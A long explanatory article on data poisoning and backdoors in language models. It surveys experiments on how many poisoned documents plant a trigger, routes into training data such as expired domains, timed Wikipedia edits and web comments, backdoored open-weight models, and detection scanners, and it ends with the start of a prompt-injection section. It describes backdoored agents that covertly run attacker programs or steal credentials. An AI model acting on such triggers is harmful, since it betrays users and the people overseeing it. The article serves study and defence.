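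Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, published training curves for each model size, which also point to a fixed number of poisoned documents. With 500 poisoned documents, all four models began to produce gibberish after 20 to 25% of training. With 250, the two largest models began at 55 to 60%. In both cases, these models had seen between 100 and 150 poisoned documents when the gibberish began. The smallest model had the highest share of poison in its data but was the slowest to learn the backdoor from 250 documents, and its perplexity rose the least.

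### Switching to German

Souly and colleagues also tested a less crude effect than gibberish, teaching a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published saved copies from many points in training. The researchers could therefore resume pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model from about the halfway point instead of starting from scratch. In each poisoned text, they put the trigger at a random position and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation.

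Souly and colleagues varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many the model had trained on. A training program processes examples in batches and adjusts the model once per batch, and the way poisoned examples were spread across batches made some difference. The attack took more poisoned examples in total when they made up half of a batch than when they made up a tenth. Souly and colleagues suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive adjustments, so extra copies within one batch are partly wasted. In another test, every example was poisoned, and the attack reached high success after four batches of 1,024. That is more than 4,000 poisoned examples, so the figure of 250 does not hold for every training setup.

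When the researchers held the learning rate fixed, those four batches worked about equally well whether the model was a quarter, half or nearly all of the way through pretraining, so training on more clean text first did not protect it.

The backdoor left accuracy on clean text intact, but at first phrases similar to the trigger could also make the model switch to German. When training returned to clean text, accuracy on these similar phrases recovered quickly, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. An attacker whose documents appear early in training might get a backdoor that is weaker but harder to discover by accident.

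### Poisoned fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model that normally refuses harmful requests, to make it comply when a request contained the trigger. For every poisoned example, the training data included a harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal. The rest was harmless questions and answers. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

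The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the size of the dataset and b the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives b ≈ 17 when n is 1,000 and b ≈ 20 when n is 100,000. The number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is barely at all. Such formulas describe the trend better than the exact number, as a second one shows. The researchers fitted it to experiments with GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that they trained to switch to German through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. It puts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, whereas the models in the experiments needed 50 to 90.

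The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5-turbo experiments, lowering the learning rate by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. This is a smaller increase than for the simple spam filter, which would need 16 times as many. An attacker who only supplies data doesn't know the learning rate and can't set it.

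The fair way to check whether poisoning has left a model's ordinary behaviour unchanged is to compare it with a model that had the same training minus the poison. One of the poisoned Llama models, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of triggered harmful requests and had a near-trigger accuracy of 93%. It looked normal or better beside a model fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, a drop a developer would certainly notice, but the clean model scored only 50%. Both scores were low partly because the models had become less likely to answer with the letter of a multiple-choice option.

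### What later clean training does

Further training on clean text gradually weakens the backdoor, even though that text almost never contains the trigger. A network uses the same parameters for many purposes, so adjusting them for other text disturbs the detector. In the German experiments, the attack's success faded slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps on clean data. The speed depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had only three mixtures to compare and drew no conclusion about which kind makes a backdoor last longest.

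Clean fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more in Llama. When all the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 clean ones afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. Poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant. If the learning rate fell towards zero during training, as it does in many training runs, they had little effect. An attack works best when the poisoned examples are spread throughout the data, which tends to happen anyway if the attacker can't control the order.

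Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked fastest. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned poisoned GPT-3.5-turbo models on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 brought the attack's success rate below 30%. For Pythia, 2,000 examples reduced it almost to zero. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, but the researchers knew that the hidden behaviour was a switch to German and chose them accordingly. A developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does could remove it this way only by luck, or by already training against that behaviour for other reasons, as developers do with harmful requests.

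### Why the number barely grows

In two sets of experiments, adding clean text did little to dilute the poison. When Souly and colleagues trained models of the same size on half, one and two times the usual amount of text, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents. In the Llama experiments, the clean data grew a hundredfold while the model stayed the same. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution expected from their extra clean text. This can't fully explain the results, because model size was constant in both sets of experiments.

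A simpler reason, suggested by the spam filter, is that clean examples contain no information about the trigger, so even a large number of them hardly counteracts what the poisoned ones teach. Clean training does weaken the backdoor slightly, which would also explain why the number isn't perfectly constant.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* might seem to contradict a constant number, because its subtitle announces "regime-dependent scaling exponents". In it, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) study how much poison harms a model's performance on clean text. They define the harm as the relative increase in perplexity, Δ, and find that it roughly follows

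Δ ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the data. A smooth model at its best setting should have a = 2, because near the bottom of a valley a small step sideways raises you only by the square of its length. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers, and built a simplified model to explain how this can happen when rare, extreme examples carry much of the information.

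In this simplified model, the exponent depends on how much clean data each feature has. With one typical choice of parameters, it is 1 if every feature has plenty of clean examples and 1/2 if each has only a few. Cutting the share of poison by a factor of 100 then reduces the harm by a factor of 100 in the first case but only 10 in the second. When a feature has few clean examples, a single poisoned one can dominate what the model learns about it. A trigger that never occurs in clean text is an extreme case of this, so the theory fits the explanation from the spam filter.

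It doesn't test that explanation, though. Halder and colleagues did not measure whether a backdoor works, and they used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do. Their exponents concern the attacker's other aim, leaving ordinary behaviour unchanged. The exponents imply that less poison does less harm to that behaviour, though not always in proportion. Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold for arbitrarily small shares.

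Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, calculate how strong a trigger must be if the attacker poisons a share π of one class. Strength here means how far the trigger moves an input away from normal ones. For a model that can only reweight fixed features, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2) as π shrinks. To represent a model that can learn a new feature, they add a single squared term. This term has zero weight without poison, but poisoning gives it a nonzero weight, and it then detects the trigger. The required strength now grows only as π^(−1/4), so an attacker with 10,000 times less poison needs a trigger 10 times as strong, rather than 100 times as strong with fixed features.

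Their experiments on image data agree with these exponents. On handwritten digits, with 1% poison and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time against the model with the extra term and 15% of the time without it. Seddik and Seddik present this as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisoned examples, but their calculation assumes unlimited data and contains only shares of the data, not numbers of examples. The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22 between the smallest and largest models of Souly and colleagues. By the π^(−1/4) rule, the larger model should have needed a trigger about twice as strong, yet the same trigger worked for both. It may have been stronger than the smallest model required. In this theory, learning new features makes backdoors easier to plant, but that doesn't yet explain why the number of poisoned examples should stay the same.

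### Larger models and more harmful behaviours

Souly and colleagues tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, and the behaviours they planted in pretraining were easy to learn and did little harm. Anthropic says it is still unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code and bypassing safety measures, which earlier research found harder to plant than gibberish.

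Later work suggests that the number of poisoned examples required depends heavily on the behaviour and the training set-up. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, with a backdoor that makes an agent use a tool without the user's knowledge. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a success rate of 90%, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000. As in the earlier study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but this backdoor required more than ten times as many as GPT-3.5-turbo had needed to learn the switch to German. Near the threshold, whether the attack worked depended on the random seed. The attacker also had to avoid using more poisoned examples than clean ones, or the model would misbehave without the trigger.

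In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a much more dangerous behaviour during pretraining, making an agent on a user's computer download and run a program from the attacker's server. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned them into agents with clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could come up naturally on that company's machines.

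| Model size | Success with a company's file paths | Success with a rare string |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These figures are for the more effective of two ways of writing the poison. The scoring also favors the attacker, because Hu and colleagues gave each prompt to the agent 32 times and counted a success if the agent ran the command at least once. They reason that a real agent meets the trigger often and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Under this scoring, a prompt that works on average once in 32 tries would count as a success about 64% of the time. Without the trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and their scores on general tests matched those of clean models.

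All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones must have learned more from the same poisoned data. This supports Souly and colleagues' idea about model size, which was hardly needed to explain their own results on gibberish. It also suggests that still larger models could be more vulnerable, although 4 billion parameters is far fewer than leading commercial models have.

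This attack used much more poisoned data than the gibberish one. A share of 0.1% here means 100 million tokens, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, down to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those documents. The largest model still sometimes ran the command at that rate. They didn't test whether a fixed number of documents would still work as the dataset grows, so the near-constant rule remains untested for a behaviour this harmful in pretraining.

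The backdoor survived the clean training that followed. For the largest model, the success rate for file paths stayed between 91% and 93% at every later stage. A few German questions had undone the switch to German, but those questions taught the exact opposite of the hidden behaviour. Hu and colleagues instead used general instructions, safety examples and ordinary computer tasks, which need not have contradicted the rule about file paths.

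### What the attacker has to know

An attacker who wants the model to output gibberish needs very little knowledge. He doesn't need to know the model's structure or see its other training data. A hobbyist with a short script could produce 250 documents in minutes. Producing 500 would take hardly any longer and would give him some margin if the victim uses a low learning rate.

Teaching a model a harmful behaviour takes more thought. For their fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues needed harmful questions that the model would normally refuse, along with answers to them. They got the answers from another model whose safeguards they had bypassed. Hu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's architecture, training settings or conversation format. To compensate, they used a commercial language model to write documents on 10,000 technical topics in up to 50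 styles.

They also found that sample conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger were usually less effective than ordinary-looking prose that states the rule as a fact, such as a note about a software update. Discovering this took many full pretraining runs, which a layperson or hobbyist could not do. But once researchers publish such a finding, others can use it without repeating the experiments, although they won't know how well it works on a different model.

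Expertise can also reduce the number of examples needed. *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) reports that in controlled tests on classifiers, five to ten poisoned examples close to the boundary between two classes were enough to move all the nearby points to the attacker's class with a probability above 95%. An attacker can sometimes find good examples without access to the victim's model. The attacker in *Diversity Matters* (2026) knows nothing about the victim's architecture or training and uses a public model to choose which examples to poison, but must be able to alter the dataset.

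This kind of efficiency has limited value for an attacker who can write as many documents as he likes. Anthropic points out that attackers were already limited more by the difficulty of getting their material into the training data than by the number of examples. An attacker who was sure that a developer would collect one of his web pages could make the page longer.

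## Getting a backdoor into a model that people use

For published documents to plant a backdoor in a commercial chatbot, a developer has to collect them and keep them through filtering, and the backdoor has to survive the rest of the model's training. The attacker then has to get the trigger in front of the finished model and gain something from the result. A popular argument leaves out these steps. It holds that anyone can backdoor a commercial chatbot, because 250 documents were enough in the experiment by Souly and colleagues and anyone can publish that many.

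A shorter route is to download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy and modify, train a backdoor into it and share the altered version. The attacker doesn't have to get past anyone's filters, but does have to persuade people to use the model.

### Whether a few documents are enough

In the gibberish experiments, 250 documents were enough to backdoor every model. But few attackers want gibberish, and a more profitable behaviour may take far more documents. Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes an agent download and run an attacker's program, using about 500,000 short documents in their main experiments. They also tried smaller fixed numbers of documents, training once for each combination of model and trigger.

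With 250 documents, none of the five models they trained ever ran the command. With 2,500, the largest model ran it for 1.4% of prompts, given 32 tries at each, and the smaller models for at most 0.1%. The documents had only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as the poison in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 contained slightly more, and the attack still hardly worked.

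These runs show that the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to a behaviour that would let an attacker take control of a computer. They don't show whether the required number of documents stays constant as models and datasets grow, because the success rates were too erratic. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the small, medium and large models.

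### Publishing where a dataset will look

Publishing poison takes no skill, and an attacker may not even have to write it, given ready-made sources such as Nightshade and Poison Fountain. The difficulty is getting it into a dataset, because developers don't collect every page on the web. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to be sure that poison gets in.

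Some training datasets are lists of links. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images with a caption for each, and everyone who wants to train on it has to download the images. Some of the domains in such a list expire because their owners stop paying for them. Anyone can then buy these domains and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who download the images later see different content.

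At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for no more than $60 a year. New datasets are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M was released, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets to see whether anyone still downloaded them, and recorded the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of attempts, the model mistook a particular picture for something the researchers had chosen. Attempts to make a safety filter treat a harmless picture as indecent succeeded more than 90% of the time.

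The other method is to put malicious text in Wikipedia. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia rather than the live site. Wikipedia makes these snapshots twice a month, going through the articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could estimate to within about half an hour when a snapshot would reach most articles. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even after somebody reverts it on the site. The researchers made no edits themselves, but used 18 months of edit records to estimate that at least 6.5% of well-timed malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

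Both methods are less useful for planting a backdoor in a chatbot than one would expect from the prices. The $60 buys control of images but not their captions, so the attacker can't write documents in which a trigger phrase precedes the text he wants. He can write text on Wikipedia, but at a success rate of 6.5% he would need to make nearly 4,000 edits within about a day to place 250 passages. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep an attacker well below their estimate.

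Dataset maintainers have since made buying expired domains less effective. Carlini and colleagues proposed that they publish a cryptographic fingerprint for each image. By the 2024 version of the paper, the maintainers of six datasets had done so, and the most popular download program could check the fingerprints. But users have to turn the check on, and they lose data when they do. In one set of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints, because even resizing an image changes its fingerprint. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no fingerprints.

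For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day so editors have time to catch vandalism. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that somebody had already bought domains to poison two datasets, by searching for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In one dataset they found a single case, a speculator whose site returned an advertisement for every image. They found none in LAION-400M, though they could examine only a sample of its millions of changed images by hand.

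### From a web page to the training data

Most text for pretraining comes from crawlers, programs that visit huge numbers of web pages and store their contents. Developers then extract the main text and discard most of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on somebody else's web page would get through this process. They copied pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use, and replaced real comments in the copies with poisoned ones. Then they ran the copies through the extraction and filtering tools used to build Dolma 3, an open training dataset.

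| Step | Share that passes | Pages left, per million crawled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| The page passes simple rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

Each page an attacker tries has about a 0.13% chance of ending up poisoned in the final dataset. To get 250 poisoned pages into it, the attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments.

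That estimate could be too low. Fewer than a quarter of the pages with comments let people post without an account, so an attacker who avoids registration would have to go through more than 800,000 pages. Some sites also block automated comments in ways that don't show in the stored page, and Graf and colleagues tested posting only on their own practice sites. A company with different crawlers and filters could also keep more or fewer of the comments.

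A more basic problem is that a comment is much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain about 9,400 words, compared with the 420,000 tokens of poison that Souly and colleagues used. Graf and colleagues borrowed the figure of 250 for their calculation but didn't test whether 250 short comments could plant a backdoor.

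Skill at writing comments seems to matter little. The researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the revised comments weren't significantly more likely to survive filtering. Ordinary comments survived only slightly more often than poisoned ones (7.2% versus 5.5%). The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a comment survives probably depends mostly on the page around it.

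Automated advertising lets anyone pay to appear on other people's sites, but this doesn't necessarily get an attacker's text into a crawl either. Graf and colleagues examined over a million advertising spaces in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code. A crawler that does run the code still misses the text, since most advertisements sit in separate frames.

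Some developers go further than filtering and have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. This is very effective against odd-looking poison. When Graf and colleagues had a model rephrase poisoned pages, gibberish survived in 1.2% of them and a trigger string meant to unlock harmful answers in 6.7%, but false claims in ordinary English survived in 65.3%. A developer who rewrites all its web text would therefore remove nearly all the poison for the only backdoor known to have been planted with 250 documents.

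All this supports Anthropic's view that access to the training data limits attackers more than the number of examples they need does. Anthropic also considers poisoning somewhat favourable to defenders, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects the dataset and the trained model. For example, an attacker who posts a comment on a web page can't change the copy that a crawler has already stored.

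### Surviving the rest of training

Developers fine-tune a pretrained model before they release it, which could erase what the model learned from poisoned data. Hu and colleagues tested this by running the whole process at a small scale. They pretrained models on poisoned text, then trained each one on about 135,000 clean examples of computer tasks and general instructions, along with 15,000 safe answers to sensitive requests. They then trained it on 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on its attempts at 200 computer tasks, which a program scored.

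The first round of this clean training made the backdoor stronger. With company file paths as the trigger, the attack's average success rate on the largest model rose from 30% after pretraining to 92% after the first round of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model hadn't yet learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests. Fine-tuning taught it to carry out requests in that format, and it applied the poisoned rule to them too. None of the test paths had appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern.

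Those rates were measured with 32 tries allowed at each prompt. In single tries at the end of training, the largest model ran the command 50.9% of the time, the middle one 10.9% and the smallest 0.7%. The results also depended heavily on the random seed, with three runs of the middle model ending between 24% and 84% on the 32-try measure. Unlike a researcher, an attacker can't repeat the training and depends on whichever run the developer does.

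Using ordinary prose instead of sample conversations mattered even more. The largest model reached its final rate of 92.7% with prose, but only 3.2% with conversations. The attack could easily have failed if the researchers had tried only conversations, the more obvious design.

Graf and colleagues got much less encouraging results for an attacker. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on comments that praised one company over a competitor. They then compared the probability each model assigned to a sentence favouring that company with the probability it assigned to the same sentence with the names swapped. In the largest model, a poisoning rate of 0.1% raised the preference for the company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning, the preference was 54.0% in the poisoned model and 51.3% in an unpoisoned one. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, while the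 largest two kept less than 15%. Larger models therefore lost more of the effect, whereas in the agent experiments they had stronger backdoors.

The difference may come from what each team planted. Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations could easily shift a general preference, because the preference affects ordinary answers. A rule about certain file paths applies only when those paths appear, so clean training offers few chances to correct it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, and the two teams also used different models and fine-tuning data.

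*AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* offers the broader reassurance that companies' existing safety training can largely fix such backdoors. This claim is based on corrective examples from Souly and colleagues, who knew which behaviour to train against. The command backdoor survived training on 15,000 safe answers that weren't aimed at a known backdoor behaviour.

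It is unclear whether a backdoor would survive in a commercial model. Many developers now train on high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning, a stage that Hu and colleagues note was missing from their experiments. Their fine-tuning was probably also much less extensive than a large company's. But the attack's success rose with model size throughout their tests, and they expect very large models to be at least as vulnerable.

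### Setting off the trigger and gaining from it

Even a backdoor that survives all this training is useless until somebody presents the trigger. Anthropic suggests that a person could put the gibberish backdoor's trigger on a website so that models fail when they read it. A site's owner might do this to keep AI systems away, and he wouldn't need anyone's help, but he probably wouldn't make much money from it.

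If the trigger is a rare string, a thief who wants to run a program on other people's computers also has to get that string into something the agent reads, such as a web page or a message. He could put instructions for the agent there instead, without waiting months for a poisoned model. The backdoor might still be worthwhile if the agent's defences block suspicious instructions but let a meaningless string through. In the agent experiments, though, the largest model ran the command in only 1.8% of single tries with the rare string.

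If the trigger is a company's file path, the attacker doesn't have to deliver it, because the victim's own requests contain it. He doesn't need access to the victim's machine or even to know when somebody uses the agent. If the attack works, the agent contacts his server, so he learns that it worked. He can also change the program on the server at any time without changing the model again.

The attacker's main weakness is that the server's address has to stay the same, because the model learned it during training. A company that discovers the address can block it, and investigators can search the web for the documents that contain it. Hu and colleagues recommend that developers run agents in isolated environments, give them as few permissions as possible, and have a person confirm risky commands. These measures work even if nobody knows the trigger. They help less against a backdoor that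 inserts subtle flaws into code, because the agent does nothing unusual. Hu and colleagues didn't test whether pretraining could plant such a backdoor.

Each premise of the popular argument has evidence behind it, but the evidence comes from different attacks. The 250 documents made models produce gibberish, the $60 bought control of images, and the backdoor that survived full training took about 500,000 documents. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to get that many documents into a dataset through comments. An outsider might plausibly get some text into a future model's training data, and could perhaps plant a crude form of sabotage. Nobody has shown that an outsider could get a profitable backdoor into a commercial model this way. It would be much easier for an insider, or for someone who controls a large website that developers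 already trust.

### Altering an open-weight model

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model has complete access to it. He can choose the training examples and the learning rate, test the result, and start again if it fails. Several people have recently shown that adding a backdoor this way is cheap.

In July 2026, Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, tried planting a backdoor in an open-weight model. According to Digital Trends, which drew on a report in The Register, she first trained the model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when instructed not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on another person's machine. The work cost less than $100 and took about an hour. Larger models were easier to compromise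 than smaller ones.

Ten examples is far fewer than the 50 to 90 that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo, and a tiny fraction of what the SilentCall experiments required. Paxton-Fear's control over the training probably explains part of the difference, since a high learning rate reduces the number of examples needed. Digital Trends reports that the model "reliably" produced vulnerable code but gives no success rate. It also doesn't mention a trigger, so the model may have written flawed code in response to ordinary requests, which would be easier to teach and to notice.

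*The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, by the blogger slabb, describes a test that the security company ProjectDiscovery ran in October 2026. For less than $50, the company put a backdoor into a 7-billion-parameter model and ran the model inside a coding agent. The agent behaved normally until it received a particular trigger phrase, and then it stole login credentials.

Other tests used broader or more ordinary triggers. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes how a researcher added a backdoor to five open-weight models with different designs. For each model he used a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters that takes much less computing power to train than the whole model. The models behaved normally in all his other tests, but they added malicious code whenever he asked them to change the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating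 system. In *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*, Goldberg used a request to summarize the day's meetings as the trigger. A user would set off that backdoor sooner or later without any action by the attacker.

*How to Backdoor Large Language Models* reports success with fewer than 100 examples and half an hour on one professional graphics card. One version of the model added a malicious script to web pages it wrote. Another, meant to detect fraud, confidently classified every email from the author's own domain as safe. The spammer wanted the same result from his false labels, but he had to outvote honest users and hope that the service would accept his reports.

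Most of these accounts come from companies that sell security services, and none is a controlled study with repeated runs. However, the costs they report are consistent with each other, and controlled experiments on fine-tuning had already shown that a small number of examples can plant a trigger. A hobbyist who can run published training code could probably repeat the simpler attacks in a weekend.

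### Persuading people to use it

An altered model can do harm only after someone installs it. The main place to share one is Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload models and people are used to downloading modified versions from strangers. Harabor, Ye and colleagues report in *Ghost Hunt* that more than 9,000 models on the site have "abliterated" in their names, meaning someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of these models, and some have had millions of downloads.

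These models would be a good place to hide a backdoor. Users can usually check a download against the original developer's file and reject it if the two differ. But an abliterated model is deliberately altered, so it never matches the original, and users can't tell from the comparison whether its maker changed anything else. They also can't expect the original developer to vouch for it. This doesn't mean that any of the 9,000 models contains a backdoor.

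Another way to attract users is to impersonate a trusted developer. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a fake copy of OpenAI's model for finding personal information in text. The attackers chose a similar name and copied the description almost word for word. Within 18 hours, the fake reached the top of Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. The attackers probably inflated those numbers to make the fake look trustworthy, so the number of victims could be far smaller. Hugging Face has since disabled access to it.

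The fake's instructions told users to run a loading script, which on Windows computers downloaded a program that stole browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. This didn't require any hidden behaviour in the model's parameters. Investigators found six more uploads with a similar script, including one that advertised an "uncensored" model. Ordinary malware suits this kind of theft better than a trained backdoor, because it works as soon as the victim runs it and doesn't need an agent with access to anything valuable.

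Malicious code of this kind is also easier to count, because scanners can look for it in the files that come with a model. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog that found 400 models with malicious code among more than a million on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%. Such scans would miss a backdoor in the parameters, which contains no code.

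A backdoor makes more sense for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A company might check all the code that comes with a downloaded model and still run the backdoored model for months inside an agent that can read private files. The attacker would have to hope that such a company chose his version, and he might never find out which companies did. For a hobbyist, finding users with something worth stealing could take much longer than the hour of training.

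### Detecting a backdoored model

Because ordinary tests miss backdoors, researchers have looked for traces poisoning leaves inside a model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes three signs the scanner uses.

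Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and testers can sometimes get a model to reproduce those examples, including the trigger. When a prompt contains the trigger, the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the text, and its output becomes much less random. Incomplete or slightly altered versions of the trigger often work too, so a tester doesn't have to find the exact phrase.

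The scanner first extracts memorised text from the model and picks out fragments that stand out. It then scores each fragment on the three signs and produces a ranked list of possible triggers. It doesn't need to know what the backdoor does or train the model further. Microsoft says the scanner produces few false alarms.

Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner has limits. It needs the model's files, so a customer who reaches a commercial model only through a website can't use it. It works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, such as the fixed command in the agent experiments. It is less suited to backdoors that write code with a different flaw each time, or that produce gibberish, which makes the output more random rather than less. A backdoor that responds to a whole situation, such as work on the Linux kernel, may not have a single phrase for the scanner to find.

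The sign based on altered triggers could also be weak in some models, because further training on clean data can make a model stop responding to near-matches, as it did in the German experiments. An attacker who trains their own model could try to get the same result.

If a scan can't show whether a model has a backdoor, a user might try to disable any backdoor without finding it. Harabor and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, using activation steering, which pushes a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it writes. A direction based on general questions about hidden behaviour, which Anthropic had earlier used to detect backdoors, worked no better than random directions. A direction based on the trigger worked better, but a user who already knew the trigger would have little need for it. No single push disabled the backdoor across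 a whole family of models without breaking them.

For most users, the best protection is therefore to know where a model came from. Downloading it from the original developer's account and checking its fingerprint would protect them from a fake like the Privacy Filter copy, but not from a dishonest developer or from poisoned data in the developer's training set.

None of these studies and reports confirms that anyone has trained a malicious backdoor into a widely used model. The trained backdoors they describe were demonstrations, and the criminals on Hugging Face used ordinary malware. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for most attacks, because a good backdoor leaves a model's normal behaviour unchanged and the tools for finding one are new. But criminals may not have tried, because they have had cheaper and faster ways to reach the same victims.

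## Prompt injection: instructions hidden in what a model reads

A criminal can misuse somebody's AI agent by putting instructions in an email, web page or shared file, without poisoning the model's training or persuading anyone to install an altered model. For this to work, the model has to read the instructions, follow them and be able to do what he wants.

### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

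Programmers have largely fixed SQL injection, the database flaw that resembles prompt injection. It arises when a program pastes what a visitor types, such as a name to look up, into a database command. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the name separately. The database determines the command's structure before it fills in the blank, so nothing the visitor types can alter that structure.

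In December 2025 David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warned that it is dangerous to treat the two problems as alike. He is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A language model, he explains, has nothing that corresponds to the blank. It calculates the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens before it:

P(next token | system prompt, user's request, email)

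Developers can put markers between the three pieces of text, but the markers are tokens too, and the model learns what they mean only from examples. With enough training, it may nearly always ignore instructions between the markers for an email, whereas a database never runs commands in the blank.

Developers also can't simply train a model to ignore every instruction in what it reads, because users sometimes want those instructions followed. A user may ask an agent to install a program by following the steps on a web page, or to carry out the requests in a colleague's email. The model must then judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write instructions that seem to.

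David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that with a language model they can only make deception less likely and limit the damage, and that they should not use a model where they can't accept the remaining risk. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, over a decade after they were first described, because many websites had adopted databases without protection. He fears a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into most of their applications.

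His argument is about the inside of the model, so it doesn't rule out firm boundaries elsewhere, such as in the ordinary program that decides which tools the model may use.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

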